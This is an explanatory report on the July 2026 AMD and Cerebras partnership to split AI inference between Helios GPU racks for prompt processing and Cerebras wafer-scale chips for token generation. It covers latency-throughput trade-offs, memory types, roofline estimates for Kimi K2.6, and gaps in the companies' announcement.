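# The AMD and Cerebras partnership on low-latency AI inference (July 2026)

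## What is low-latency AI inference, and who are AMD and Cerebras?

On 23 July 2026, two American chip companies, AMD and Cerebras Systems, announced a joint service for low-latency AI inference. Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests, such as those sent to a chatbot or coding assistant, and latency means delay. AMD's machines will process each user's prompt, and Cerebras' machines will generate the answer (AMD, 2026). Low-latency inference is for customers who care how quickly they get an answer, some of whom will pay double for a faster one.

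### One request, from prompt to answer

A programmer might fix a bug with a coding agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly to work through a software task. The agent sends the model a long file with an instruction to fix the bug, and the model returns a short edit. Before the model reads the file, software splits it into tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a large page of documentation at about 25,000. In this example, the file has 25,000 tokens and the edit has 1,500.

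The first stage of inference is prefill. The model processes the whole prompt, many tokens at once, which is possible because all its tokens are already available. It computes intermediate results for each token, and the machine stores them in memory as the key-value (KV) cache so they don't have to be computed again. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer.

In the next stage, decode, the model writes the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. At every step, the machine reads the KV cache and the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, from memory, and then adds the new token's results to the cache. The short edit therefore takes about 1,500 sequential steps, while the machine processed the much longer file in a few large passes.

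The programmer first waits for the answer to start, which includes the time for prefill, and then for the rest of it to arrive. The usual measure of how fast the rest arrives is interactivity, the number of tokens per second that one user receives. *Interactivity*, a glossary entry from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches and benchmarks AI chips, gives the example of 50 tokens per second, or a new token about every 20 milliseconds. At that rate the 1,500-token edit takes 30 seconds to arrive, compared with two seconds at 750 tokens per second.

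Real requests from coding agents can be far longer than this one. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions from the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and most of that text repeats what the agent sent a moment earlier. A system that kept every old KV cache could in theory reuse about 99% of a typical prompt and run prefill only on the new text.

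### Why fast tokens cost more

Operators also care about throughput, the number of tokens per second that a system produces for all its users together. Benchmarks often divide it by the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the highly parallel chips that do most AI work). Throughput largely determines the cost of producing each token, but raising it tends to reduce interactivity.

The reason is batching. Once a chip has fetched the model's parameters from memory for a decode step, it can use them to produce one token for one user, or one token each for many users in little more time. Operators therefore group requests into a batch and process them together. A bigger batch produces more tokens per step, but each step takes longer, so every user in the batch waits longer for the next token. A small batch gives a few users quick answers but leaves much of the chip's capacity idle. Shan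 and colleagues compare a large batch to a bus, which spreads its cost over many passengers who must all wait through the shared stops, and a small batch to a race car, which gets one or two people there sooner at a much higher cost per person.

In one configuration that Shan and colleagues plot, raising interactivity about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, cuts throughput about thirtyfold, from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. The GPU costs its owner the same per hour either way, as *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026) points out, so the hardware cost of each token is about thirty times higher at the higher speed.

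Prices also rise with speed, though less steeply. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 if the customer can wait for a batch job, $20 at standard speed and $40 in fast mode. Input prices rise in the same proportions, so the programmer's request, including both the file and the edit, would cost 6.5, 13 or 26 cents, ignoring discounts for reused text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists batch work at half the standard price and fast mode at double.

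The extra money buys faster decoding. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation promises up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, but says the gain is mainly in that rate, not in the time to the first token. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference* argues that operators can offer such modes without special hardware by running smaller batches on the GPUs they already have. This explanation comes from outside Anthropic, but it is plausible because doubling the price for at most 2.5 times the speed looks like a modest step along the curve that Shan and colleagues drew.

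Larger steps are possible on a GPU, but harder. Shan and colleagues report that TileRT, a program that rearranges how Nvidia GPUs carry out decode, reached 340 tokens per second for one user on an eight-GPU server. The server could handle only one request at a time.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a limited preview of its fastest tier, which runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times its standard speed, which would put the standard speed at a little over 50 tokens per second.

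Throughput and interactivity trade off sharply, so a throughput figure means little without the interactivity at which it was measured. A machine can look several times better than its rival simply because it ran at a lower speed per user. SemiAnalysis recommends that operators first choose the speed their users need, then maximize throughput at that speed.

### Who pays for speed

Not long ago few people had a reason to. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* recalls that the old test of a fast enough model was human reading speed, about 10 tokens per second. The test made sense while a person read every word. Models now reason at length before they answer, and agents call them in long loops, so people never read most of the tokens and simply wait for the end result. If the programmer's agent needs 40 edits of 1,500 tokens to finish its task, decode alone takes 20 minutes at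 50 tokens per second and 80 seconds at 750. (Prefill, and the time the agent spends running tests, come on top, and faster decode does nothing for either.)

Live voice is the other clear use for low-latency inference. A pause that would go unnoticed in a written answer is awkward in conversation, especially with systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI also describes less obvious uses from its Ultrafast preview: engineers diagnosing outages in progress, banks checking suspicious transactions, and shops answering questions before customers leave.

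Plenty of work doesn't need low-latency inference. A company that wants a million documents summarized by Monday will buy the cheapest tokens it can get. Anthropic advises customers to reserve fast mode for live debugging and rapid code changes, and to use standard speed for batch processing, long autonomous tasks, and the automated pipelines that test and release software.

AMD lists "agentic workflows" among the uses that demand faster responses, whereas Anthropic, which sells the agents, would run many of them at normal speed. These positions are compatible because "agent" covers both a helper that a programmer watches and a job that runs overnight, but that range makes the market for fast hardware hard to size. SemiAnalysis reports that long, multi-turn agent sessions now dominate inference traffic, but this doesn't establish for what share of them customers would pay a premium. Shan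 and colleagues treat the split between fast and normal-speed demand as difficult to forecast and likely to shift, which is a risk for anyone who buys machines that are only good for fast inference.

### Two kinds of memory

eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) explains that decode repeatedly reads the model's data. Its speed therefore depends heavily on how quickly a chip can access its memory. Chip designers have two main memory options, one larger and one faster.

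High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor. It is fast, and a GPU can have enough to hold a good part of a large model along with many users' KV caches. It is also in short supply. *Speed, supply chains, and strategy converge in Nvidia's $20 billion quasi-acquisition*, an article in The Decoder on Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq, cites reports that South Korea's SK hynix had sold its entire 2026 production by October 2025, and that it and its rival Samsung had raised their 2026 prices for one generation of HBM by nearly 20%.

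SRAM is memory built into the processor itself, right next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. It is much faster than HBM, and chips that use it instead of HBM avoid the HBM shortage. But SRAM takes up room on the processor, so it costs far more per gigabyte. Even Cerebras' enormous processor holds only 44 gigabytes. A small model of 7 billion parameters needs about 7 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, The Decoder notes, and fits easily. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 1,000 gigabytes at the same precision, so its operator would have to spread it over more than twenty of these processors.

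### The two companies

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is the second-largest maker of data-centre GPUs, after Nvidia. Its two main data-centre products are Instinct GPUs, which rely on HBM, and EPYC processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary servers. Its data-centre revenue reached a record $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 97% on a year earlier (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That figure covers both products and does not separate out AI chips. AMD is competing for the AI market mainly with Helios, a rack that combines 72 Instinct GPUs with EPYC processors and networking. According to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Meta had begun testing them. Anthropic has separately committed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of Instinct capacity, with the first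 half due in early to mid-2027, according to eWeek.

Cerebras, of Sunnyvale, California, is much smaller and makes a much stranger chip. Chipmakers normally print many processors on a disc of silicon, the wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece and turns it into a single giant processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine, which gives it room for an unusual amount of SRAM. The company listed on Nasdaq on 14 May 2026. It sold shares at $185 and raised $5.5 billion, in what was then the largest flotation of the year, and the price closed its first day up 68%, for a market value of $67 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026). (The total came to about $6.38 billion once the underwriters had taken up their option on extra shares, as Cerebras (2026) announced the next day.)

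The business behind that valuation is still small. Cerebras made a loss in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $210.8 million, about a fortieth of the revenue of AMD's data-centre division. It also relies on a few customers, and in its warning to investors in the July announcement it named OpenAI, Amazon's cloud arm AWS and two organisations in the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft has since signed a deal too, and Cerebras' shares rose 17% on that news and its growing revenue, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, November 2026).

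Cerebras's revenue is also shifting from hardware to services. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) puts cloud and other services at $141.9 million of the quarter's revenue, up 265% in a year, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cerebras increasingly runs its machines in its own data centres and charges customers to use them, so it now bears the cost of running them.

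## What did AMD and Cerebras announce in July 2026?

AMD and Cerebras announced their partnership at Advancing AI 2026, AMD's annual event in San Francisco, on the day AMD launched the Helios rack that the joint service depends on. The terms appear in a short joint release from AMD (2026) and Cerebras. Most of the release's statements about the joint system are in the future tense, though its title refers to an "Industry-Leading" inference "Solution", which sounds like a finished product. In *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*, Tom's Hardware described plans to develop a platform, which is closer to the text of the release.

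### One workflow on two machines

The companies describe a "single disaggregated inference workflow". Disaggregated inference means running prefill and decode on separate machines and sending the KV cache from one to the other. In the earlier coding agent example, Helios would process the long file, the Wafer-Scale Engine would generate the short edit, and the programmer would presumably notice only a single service.

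AMD and Cerebras are aiming the partnership at "the ultra-low-latency segment of the inference market", for uses such as coding, real-time copilots, live agents, robotics and scientific discovery. AMD presents Helios on its own as the foundation for high-throughput and "balanced" work in the rest of the data centre. So AMD is adding a Cerebras machine only for the fastest end of the market, where GPUs become very expensive per token.

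Some of the coverage confused the roles of AMD's chips. The Tom's Hardware headline pairs Cerebras' engine with AMD's EPYC processors, but the joint release does not mention EPYC and attributes the throughput to Instinct GPUs. Helios does contain EPYC chips, 18 for every 72 GPUs according to AMD's main release from the event. They are the rack's host processors, which run its ordinary software and keep the GPUs supplied with data.

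Tom's Hardware also reversed the chips' strengths in its opening, crediting AMD's with low latency and Cerebras' with high throughput, although later paragraphs get the split right. ITPro's *AMD partners with Cerebras for ultra-low latency AI infrastructure* makes a smaller error in saying that high-volume workloads prioritize "maximum code generation". The companies wrote "token generation", and they instead listed coding among the jobs that need a quick response.

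### Plans and expectations

Cerebras plans to deploy Helios systems in its own data centres. The companies expect to offer the joint service first through Cerebras' own cloud service, Cerebras Cloud, in the second half of 2026.

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, gave the same outline at the event. She spoke of offering fast inference through Cerebras' cloud service and bringing the product to market later in the year, according to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *AMD苏姿丰：与Cerebras系统将推出结合AMD Helios GPU服务器机架与Cerebras晶圆级芯片的AI推理方案*. Julie Choi, Cerebras' marketing chief, was slightly more specific in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). According to that article, Helios systems are due to arrive in Cerebras' data centres before the end of 2026, and joint efforts to sell the service are due to start by then too.

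The companies call this a "technical partnership", meaning that they will do engineering work together. The release does not commit either company to buy, sell or install a stated quantity of anything, and Cerebras could scale back or drop its deployment plan without breaking any public promise. SiliconANGLE's description of the deal as "a production infrastructure commitment" is therefore too strong. A purchase contract may well exist, but the announcement is not evidence of one.

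The efficiency figure, up to five times more tokens per second per watt, is also an expectation, and it comes from modelling. The baseline is a system made only of Cerebras machines, although SiliconANGLE described it more broadly as "existing solutions".

Both companies attached warnings about forward-looking statements, the legal term for forecasts and plans. AMD's warning covers the joint system's performance, availability, deployment, timing and expected benefits. Cerebras' warning covers similar topics and also costs.

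Such warnings are routine. A 1995 American law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, gives companies some protection from shareholder lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they label the forecasts and warn of the risks. AMD's list includes risks such as climate change and grey-market sales, so its length is not a sign of doubt about this deal.

A few of the risks, though, bear directly on the joint service, which needs racks full of scarce HBM, space to house them, and a cloud business able to pay for them. AMD warns that it may not get enough components, such as memory, and that outside manufacturers may not make its products on time or in sufficient quantity. Cerebras warns that it may not secure enough data-centre capacity or capital to support its cloud business, which it describes as early-stage.

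Cerebras also disclaims any duty to update its statements unless the law requires it. A missed date might therefore pass without an announcement.

### What the companies left out

The release does not include a price for the service or a value for the deal. Three days later, eWeek noted that the companies had not published a list of supported models, a firm launch date or any service-level commitments, which are guarantees about matters such as speed and reliability. The only model in the release is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It appears in a footnote as the basis for the efficiency estimate, which does not confirm that customers will be able to use it through the service. The companies also did not specify which generation of the Wafer-Scale Engine they would use.

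AMD and Cerebras also did not say how many racks the deal involves, which may be the most important omission for judging its size. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the cost of one Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million, though this is a press figure and not a price from the partnership. At that price, Cerebras' entire revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would buy about forty racks. "Plans to deploy" could therefore mean anything from a pilot project to an investment that Cerebras would need outside money to make.

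It is unclear who would sell Cerebras the racks. Helios is a design that other manufacturers build and sell, according to eWeek, and AMD names HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro among them. The release does not specify whether Cerebras would buy the racks outright or pay for them in some other way. It also does not mention AMD's shareholding in Cerebras.

AMD and Cerebras wrote of "connecting" their two engines but did not identify the network that would carry the KV cache or the software that would coordinate the work. Both Tom's Hardware and eWeek noticed this. The omission is odd because each company already makes its own product, and the connection is the main thing the partnership would add.

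The release also contains nothing about exclusivity. Cerebras was already pursuing a similar service with AWS, in which Amazon's Trainium chips handle prefill. On 1 December 2026, Cerebras announced the same division of labour with Nvidia, AMD's main rival, whose GPUs will process the prompts while Cerebras' systems generate the tokens. BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) describes this as a multiyear deal. Evidently AMD had no exclusive right to supply the prefill half, or at least none that lasted until December. Nothing in the July release would stop AMD from finding another partner for decode.

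The December announcement also shows how much more AMD and Cerebras could have disclosed in July. Nvidia named the machines on both sides (GB300 NVL72 racks and Cerebras CS-3 systems) and the software that coordinates them (Dynamo). *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) identifies KVPortal as the Cerebras software that moves the cached data across. There is a reference design that other data-centre operators can follow, and Nvidia reported that deployments in customers' data centres had begun.

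### Can customers buy the combined system?

The July release has no such blueprint, but according to one trade report on the AMD deal, customers would be able to configure Helios systems with Cerebras processors themselves. The headline of a Taiwanese report, TechNews' *Cerebras AI 晶片導入 AMD Helios 機櫃 股價揚近 5%* (2026), similarly describes Cerebras' chips going into Helios racks.

Neither of AMD's releases supports this. The joint release places Helios "alongside" Cerebras' technology, and the only location it gives for the AMD racks is Cerebras' own data centres. The wafer-scale processor comes inside Cerebras' own system, so fitting it into a GPU rack would require a new product, and neither company announced one in writing.

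The claim may have come from remarks on stage by Andrew Feldman, Cerebras' chief executive. TechNews relied on the broadcaster CNBC's account of those remarks, which may have gone further than the release. Another possible source is the efficiency footnote, which includes the warning that "system manufacturers may vary configurations". But AMD attaches that sentence to other performance figures too, and it has nothing to do with what customers can order.

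Cerebras Cloud was the only channel the companies announced, so in July a customer could not order the combined system to run on its own premises. The companies wrote that the service would be available "first" and "initially" through Cerebras Cloud, which suggests they had not ruled out selling to other operators later.

### A small item at a large event

AMD's main release covers the Cerebras partnership in one bullet point, which gives no quantity and appears below three much larger customers. Anthropic may deploy 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. OpenAI expected to speed up its Helios deployments throughout 2027, Meta was preparing for what AMD called "gigawatt-scale deployments", and ITPro reported a new commitment from Microsoft. AMD also named nine AI labs and cloud providers that had chosen Helios. Cerebras was not one of them, although the list ended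 with "and others".

At the price Mujtaba gives, even an order for a hundred racks would equal only about 6% of AMD's data-centre revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It would cost Cerebras about two and a half times its own revenue for that quarter.

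## Why do reading a prompt and writing an answer call for different hardware?

A language model does much the same arithmetic on every token, whether it is reading a prompt (prefill) or writing an answer (decode). But in prefill the chip fetches a parameter from memory once and applies it to thousands of tokens, while in decode it fetches the same parameter again for each new token. Prefill therefore tends to be limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic, and decode by how fast it reads memory. A chip that is excellent at both is expensive.

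### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it reads from memory. Engineers use it to estimate speed with the roofline rule:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read per second. Suppose a chip can perform 1,000 operations per second and read 10 bytes per second. A job that needs 5 operations per byte runs at only 50 operations per second, because it has to wait for data from memory. A job that needs 200 operations per byte runs at the full 1,000 operations per second and is limited by arithmetic instead. The two limits meet at 100 operations per byte, the chip's balance point. Jobs below that point speed up only with more bandwidth, while jobs above it need faster arithmetic.

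The rule gives a ceiling. It leaves out other delays, such as traffic between chips, and these can be large.

### Kimi K2.6 on an AMD GPU

Kimi K2.6, the model behind the companies' efficiency estimate, illustrates how much the two stages differ. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for any one token, and a native 4-bit format. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In nearly every layer, each token uses only eight of 384 small networks, called experts, plus one that all tokens share.

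Each of the model's roughly 32 billion active parameters takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 64 billion operations. A 4-bit parameter occupies half a byte, so one decode step for one user reads about 16 GB, which works out to 4 operations per byte read.

A 10,000-token prompt needs 10,000 times as many operations, or 6.4 × 10^14. Between them, its tokens will use practically every expert, so the chip has to read the whole model, roughly 500 GB, but in a single pass it does this only once. That comes to about 1,280 operations per byte. (The sum omits the work of relating the prompt's tokens to one another, which grows with the square of the prompt's length and makes prefill heavier still on arithmetic.)

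AMD rates the MI455X, the GPU in Helios, at 20 petaflops (20 × 10^15 operations per second) for 8-bit arithmetic, with 23.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its balance point is about 860 operations per byte. The 10,000-token prefill is above that and can in principle keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy. Decode for one user would leave more than 99% of them idle.

In the earlier coding example, writing the 1,500-token edit takes about a seventeenth as much arithmetic as reading the 25,000-token file. Yet under the rule, one MI455X would take about a second to write the edit and only 0.08 seconds to read the file, assuming it could hold the whole model, which is slightly too large for it.

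These inputs are slightly simplified, because the 4-bit compression applies only to the mixture-of-experts components, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the card for an earlier model whose format K2.6 reuses. In *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-INT4-RTN*, casperhansen, a developer who reproduced the format, narrows this to the routed experts, of which each token uses only a few. Every token uses the remaining parameters, so if they take 16 bits each, both stages read about 16 GB more. Decode then reads about 32 GB per step and prefill about 516 GB. This widens the gap between the stages, to about 2 operations per byte for decode and 1,240 for prefill.

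The choice of 8-bit arithmetic matters more. At 4 bits, AMD's peak doubles and the balance point rises to about 1,720, which would make the 10,000-token prompt memory-limited, though the 25,000-token file would still be well above the balance point. But 8 bits is more realistic, because Kimi compresses only its stored weights to 4 bits and natively calculates with 16-bit values. AMD's own engineers converted those values to 8 bits to speed up Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture.

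### What batching can and can't fix

The usual way to raise decode's low intensity is batching, which lets multiple users share each read of the weights. In a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, intensity rises in proportion to the number of users in the batch. With 4-bit weights, about 215 users would bring decode up to the MI455X's balance point.

This works well on a dense model, at least while the text is short. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports tests of the small dense model Llama2-7B on one Nvidia A100, an older GPU. With 100-token prompts and answers, going from one user to 32 raised total output from 84 to 2,144 tokens per second, while each user's wait per token rose only from about 12 milliseconds to 15.

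Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model much less at first, because different users' tokens go to different experts, so each added user means more weights to read. The table applies the roofline rule to Kimi K2.6 with 4-bit weights throughout. It assumes tokens spread evenly over the experts and ignores KV caches.

| Users in batch | Weights read per step | Operations per byte | Time per step | Total output |
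|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 4 | 1× | 1× |
| 8 | 84 GB | 6 | 5× | 1.5× |
| 64 | 380 GB | 11 | 24× | 2.7× |
| 512 | 510 GB | 64 | 32× | 16× |

Going from one user to 64 makes everyone's tokens arrive 24 times more slowly, while the system's total output less than triples. At 512 users, the system already reads nearly every expert at each step, so adding more users slows it only slightly. Reaching the balance point would still take almost 7,000 users in one batch. A low-latency service has to run small batches, and those are the batches on which a GPU runs a model like this least efficiently.

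KV caches further reduce the gain from batching. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* that users can share the model's weights but each has a separate cache, so a larger batch adds cache traffic without adding any reuse. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, puts the cache of a model derived from Kimi K2 at about 35 kilobytes per token. At that size, 64 users with 25,000 tokens each would add 56 GB of reading to every step. With 140,000 tokens each, the median prompt length in SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, they would add about 315 GB, almost as much as the weights.

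The caches also have to fit in memory. When Usami and colleagues ran 32 requests on the A100 with 1,600 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens, its memory had room for less than half of the cached tokens, so the software made some requests wait. Total output dropped to 553 tokens per second.

Decode is usually still limited by memory bandwidth, even in large batches. Hadidi modelled 64 deployments of large future models, each already tuned for efficiency, and then changed only the decode hardware. Doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39–49%, while doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%.

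### From two pools of GPUs to two kinds of chip

Engineers first separated the stages without changing the chips. When one GPU handles both, a long new prompt holds up answers already under way. Two early systems, Splitwise and DistServe, put prefill and decode on separate groups of machines. DistServe, published in 2024, let operators size each group independently. According to Usami and colleagues, it achieved substantially higher goodput, the rate of requests a system can handle while meeting its targets for delay.

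Hadidi now describes the approach as standard industry practice. It suits agents well because their prompts are long. In simulations at equal power, Forys and colleagues found that separating the stages raised throughput by up to 1.82 times for agent workloads, compared with 1.29 times for an ordinary chatbot.

Using identical chips for prefill and decode still wastes memory bandwidth. During prefill of the 25,000-token file, an MI455X would need only about a quarter of its bandwidth to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, and HBM is costly. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) makes the same criticism of Nvidia's R200, a GPU with similar bandwidth. In its example, the bandwidth left unused in prefill wastes $0.90 per GPU per hour.

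One approach is to run prefill on chips with cheaper memory. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses accelerators with GDDR, which is cheaper than HBM, for prefill and HBM GPUs for decode. On request patterns recorded from real services, this setup achieved up to 3.2 times the goodput of the best systems with a single type of memory, and up to 4.8 times the goodput per dollar. The models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than Kimi K2.6. *SPAD* (2025) proposes designing separate chips for prefill and decode, which would roughly match Nvidia's H100 at lower cost and power.

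By this logic, AMD's Helios racks are an odd choice for prefill, because they are full of expensive memory that prefill hardly uses. The best argument for them is that they are flexible. They can also decode for customers who don't need fast responses, and their large memory has room for old KV caches. *SPAD* itself warns against cutting too much from a specialized chip, since it may have to take over the other stage when demand shifts.

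Existing chips already differ in how well they handle prefill and decode. *PDD* (2026) compares accelerators from unnamed vendors with a server of eight H100s. One chip reached 57% of the server's prefill throughput but only 39% of its decode throughput. Another reached 42% for prefill and 56% for decode. The two chips ran different models, so they can be compared only loosely.

Cerebras' half of the partnership looks like a much more natural fit. Cerebras' *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (2026) puts its wafer's memory bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, about 900 times the MI455X's. Usami and colleagues provide the nearest independent evidence, though for a different machine, a 72-card GroqRack that also keeps the model in SRAM. The GroqRack's balance point is about 2 operations per byte, compared with 195 for the A100.

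The A100 took 0.1 seconds to read a 1,600-token prompt (prefill), while the GroqRack took 4.1 seconds. When writing an answer for a single user (decode), the GroqRack took 3 milliseconds per token and the A100 took 12 to 14. The A100 produced more total output than the GroqRack when serving more than four users at a time.

Usami and colleagues then estimated how a pair would perform, with the A100 reading the prompt and the GroqRack writing the answer. For a 1,600-token prompt and a 1,600-token answer, their figures imply about 22 seconds on the A100 alone, 9 on the GroqRack alone and a little over 5 on the pair, even with a slow network between them. But nobody built this pair, and the estimate leaves out cost, which is a large omission because the A100 is a single GPU and the GroqRack is a full rack. The GroqRack's prefill was also poor partly because its software fed in the prompt one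 token at a time.

The experiment also shows that bandwidth figures can greatly overstate a speed advantage. The GroqRack's nominal memory bandwidth is 3,600 times the A100's, but it generated text only about four times faster. According to the roofline rule, it could produce a token every few microseconds. Each token actually took 3 milliseconds, and most of that time presumably went to steps the rule leaves out, such as passing results between cards and choosing each token on a host processor.

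SRAM also does badly in studies that optimize for volume. Forys and colleagues used a search program to select a hypothetical chip design for each part of the work. For long prompts, it selected the chips with the most arithmetic capacity for prefill and those with the most HBM for decode. It never chose SRAM, but the SRAM options held only 0.1 GB each, far less than a wafer holds. Hadidi found that the large models' weights would not fit on SRAM chips within a power budget of 128 kilowatts.

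Neither result is strong evidence against a low-latency service. Forys and colleagues ranked designs by throughput, and Hadidi's main comparison requires only 20 tokens per second per user. When Hadidi plotted existing accelerators by speed, Cerebras' WSE-3 was the fastest in the SRAM group. The case for using SRAM in decode depends on customers being willing to pay for speed.

### When splitting loses

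Separating the stages helps only if there is enough prefill work to justify it. In the custom-chip simulations by Forys and colleagues, answers averaged 1,000 tokens. With prompts of 10 or 1,000 tokens, a single pool of machines outperformed separate prefill and decode pools for all eight models. With 100,000-token prompts, separate pools did better for seven of the eight.

The same simulator's results were less consistent for GPUs that customers can rent from AWS. On those GPUs, separating the two stages was better for every model with 10-token prompts, for only four models with 1,000-token prompts, and for seven with 100,000-token prompts. Inferring a universal threshold from either set of results would be unwise.

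Very short answers are also a problem, because they leave too little decode to speed up. Usami and colleagues calculate that, over a slow network, their hypothetical pair would lose to the A100 alone if the prompt were more than about 50 times as long as the answer. Sorting long documents into categories is an example. The earlier coding request, at about 17 to 1, would fall below that threshold, although the threshold depends on the model and the network.

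Changes in the ratio of prompt length to answer length are a harder problem for operators. If they have too much prefill hardware, some of it sits idle while decode catches up, and if they have too little, the decode machines wait. *Cronus* (2025) describes both failures in clusters of unequal GPUs. If the stronger GPUs handle prefill, they periodically run out of work because the weaker ones can't decode fast enough, but if the weaker GPUs handle prefill, long prompts pile up on them.

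Caching can greatly reduce the amount of prompt reading relative to answer writing. If a system reused the repeated 99% of a typical prompt in SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, it would have only about 1,400 tokens left to process. If an operator had bought enough Helios racks to read every prompt afresh, most of them would then sit almost idle. The remaining prefill would also suit the racks less well, because it would perform only about 180 operations per byte of weights unless the software combined new text from several users.

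Putting prefill and decode chips in separate racks at least lets an operator adjust the ratio between them. Patel and colleagues criticized an Nvidia design for fixing that ratio by putting both kinds of chip in the same rack. Hadidi estimates that when an operator commits early to hardware and settings and the models then change, the median loss of goodput is 36%. Changing how the same machines divide the work reduces the estimated loss to 9%.

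In March 2026, four months before the AMD announcement, Cerebras introduced a similar project with AWS. Cerebras (2026) wrote that splitting the two stages between machines is "ideal when you have large, stable workloads", but acknowledged that most customers run a mix of workloads for which the traditional approach, with both stages on the same machine, is still ideal. SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras’ wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026) attributes the passage to James Wang, Cerebras' director of product marketing.

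Cerebras planned to offer both arrangements on AWS so that customers could choose the one that suited each workload. Cerebras Cloud will presumably need both too. A single large customer with a steady stream of long, fresh prompts could keep the AMD racks busy, but a group of smaller customers whose usage varies would be harder to plan for.

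## What do a Helios rack and a wafer-scale engine each do well?

A Helios rack can do about 90 times as much arithmetic per second as one Cerebras wafer, and it has about 700 times as much memory. But the wafer can read its memory about 12 times as fast as the whole rack can read its own. These specifications suggest using the rack to process prompts and the wafer to generate answers. But the wafer's speed advantage is much smaller in practice than the specifications suggest, and a large model needs many wafers.

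### Helios: 72 GPUs in one rack

AMD's previous AI systems were mostly servers with eight GPUs. Helios treats a whole rack as one machine. It has 18 compute trays, each with four Instinct MI455X GPUs and one EPYC "Venice" host processor. Each GPU has 432 GB of HBM4, the current generation of HBM, and reads it at 23.3 terabytes per second. AMD (2026) puts the rack's totals at 31 terabytes of memory, 1.7 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1.4 exaflops (1,400 petaflops) of peak 8-bit arithmetic. These totals are the figures for one GPU multiplied by 72, so a job gets the full benefit only if software can keep all 72 GPUs busy.

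The GPUs exchange data through 12 switches in the middle of the rack. Every GPU connects to every switch, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. The links use UALink over Ethernet, a protocol for connecting AI chips that runs on standard Ethernet hardware, and carry 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction for each GPU. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) report in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD has no switch of its own and depends on Broadcom's, and that the rack's cabling has slowed early production. If one switch fails, the rack loses about 8% of its internal bandwidth and keeps running, according to AMD's engineering blog.

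Liquid cooling removes roughly 89% of the rack's heat, and capacitors give the system time to shut down cleanly if the building loses power. Neither the blog nor AMD's launch page gives the rack's power draw, even though the partnership's main claim is about tokens per watt.

Helios is good at prefill because its arithmetic circuits can process many tokens of a long prompt at once. Kimi K2.6 needs about 64 billion operations per token, so a rack running at its peak rate could read about 22 million tokens per second, or about 900 of the 25,000-token files in the earlier coding example. No real system reaches its peak, but prefill can get closer than decode because the GPUs can work on some of the prompt's thousands of tokens while the results for others are still in transit.

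The MI455X also has instructions that convert compressed 4-bit values into the formats its arithmetic circuits use, which should help with Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights.

A Helios rack also has enough memory to hold the caches of many long sessions. At 35 kilobytes per token, the KV cache for a 140,000-token agent session takes about 4.9 GB. A rack with one copy of Kimi K2.6 would have room for roughly 6,000 such caches. The EPYC processors have up to 36 terabytes of ordinary memory as well, where an operator could keep the caches of idle sessions.

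A single user benefits much less from the 72 GPUs. One MI455X would need about 0.7 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights for each decode step of Kimi K2.6, which would limit it to around 1,450 tokens per second even if the whole model fitted in its memory. Spreading the reading over more GPUs shortens it, but the GPUs then have to exchange results within each layer before they can start the next one.

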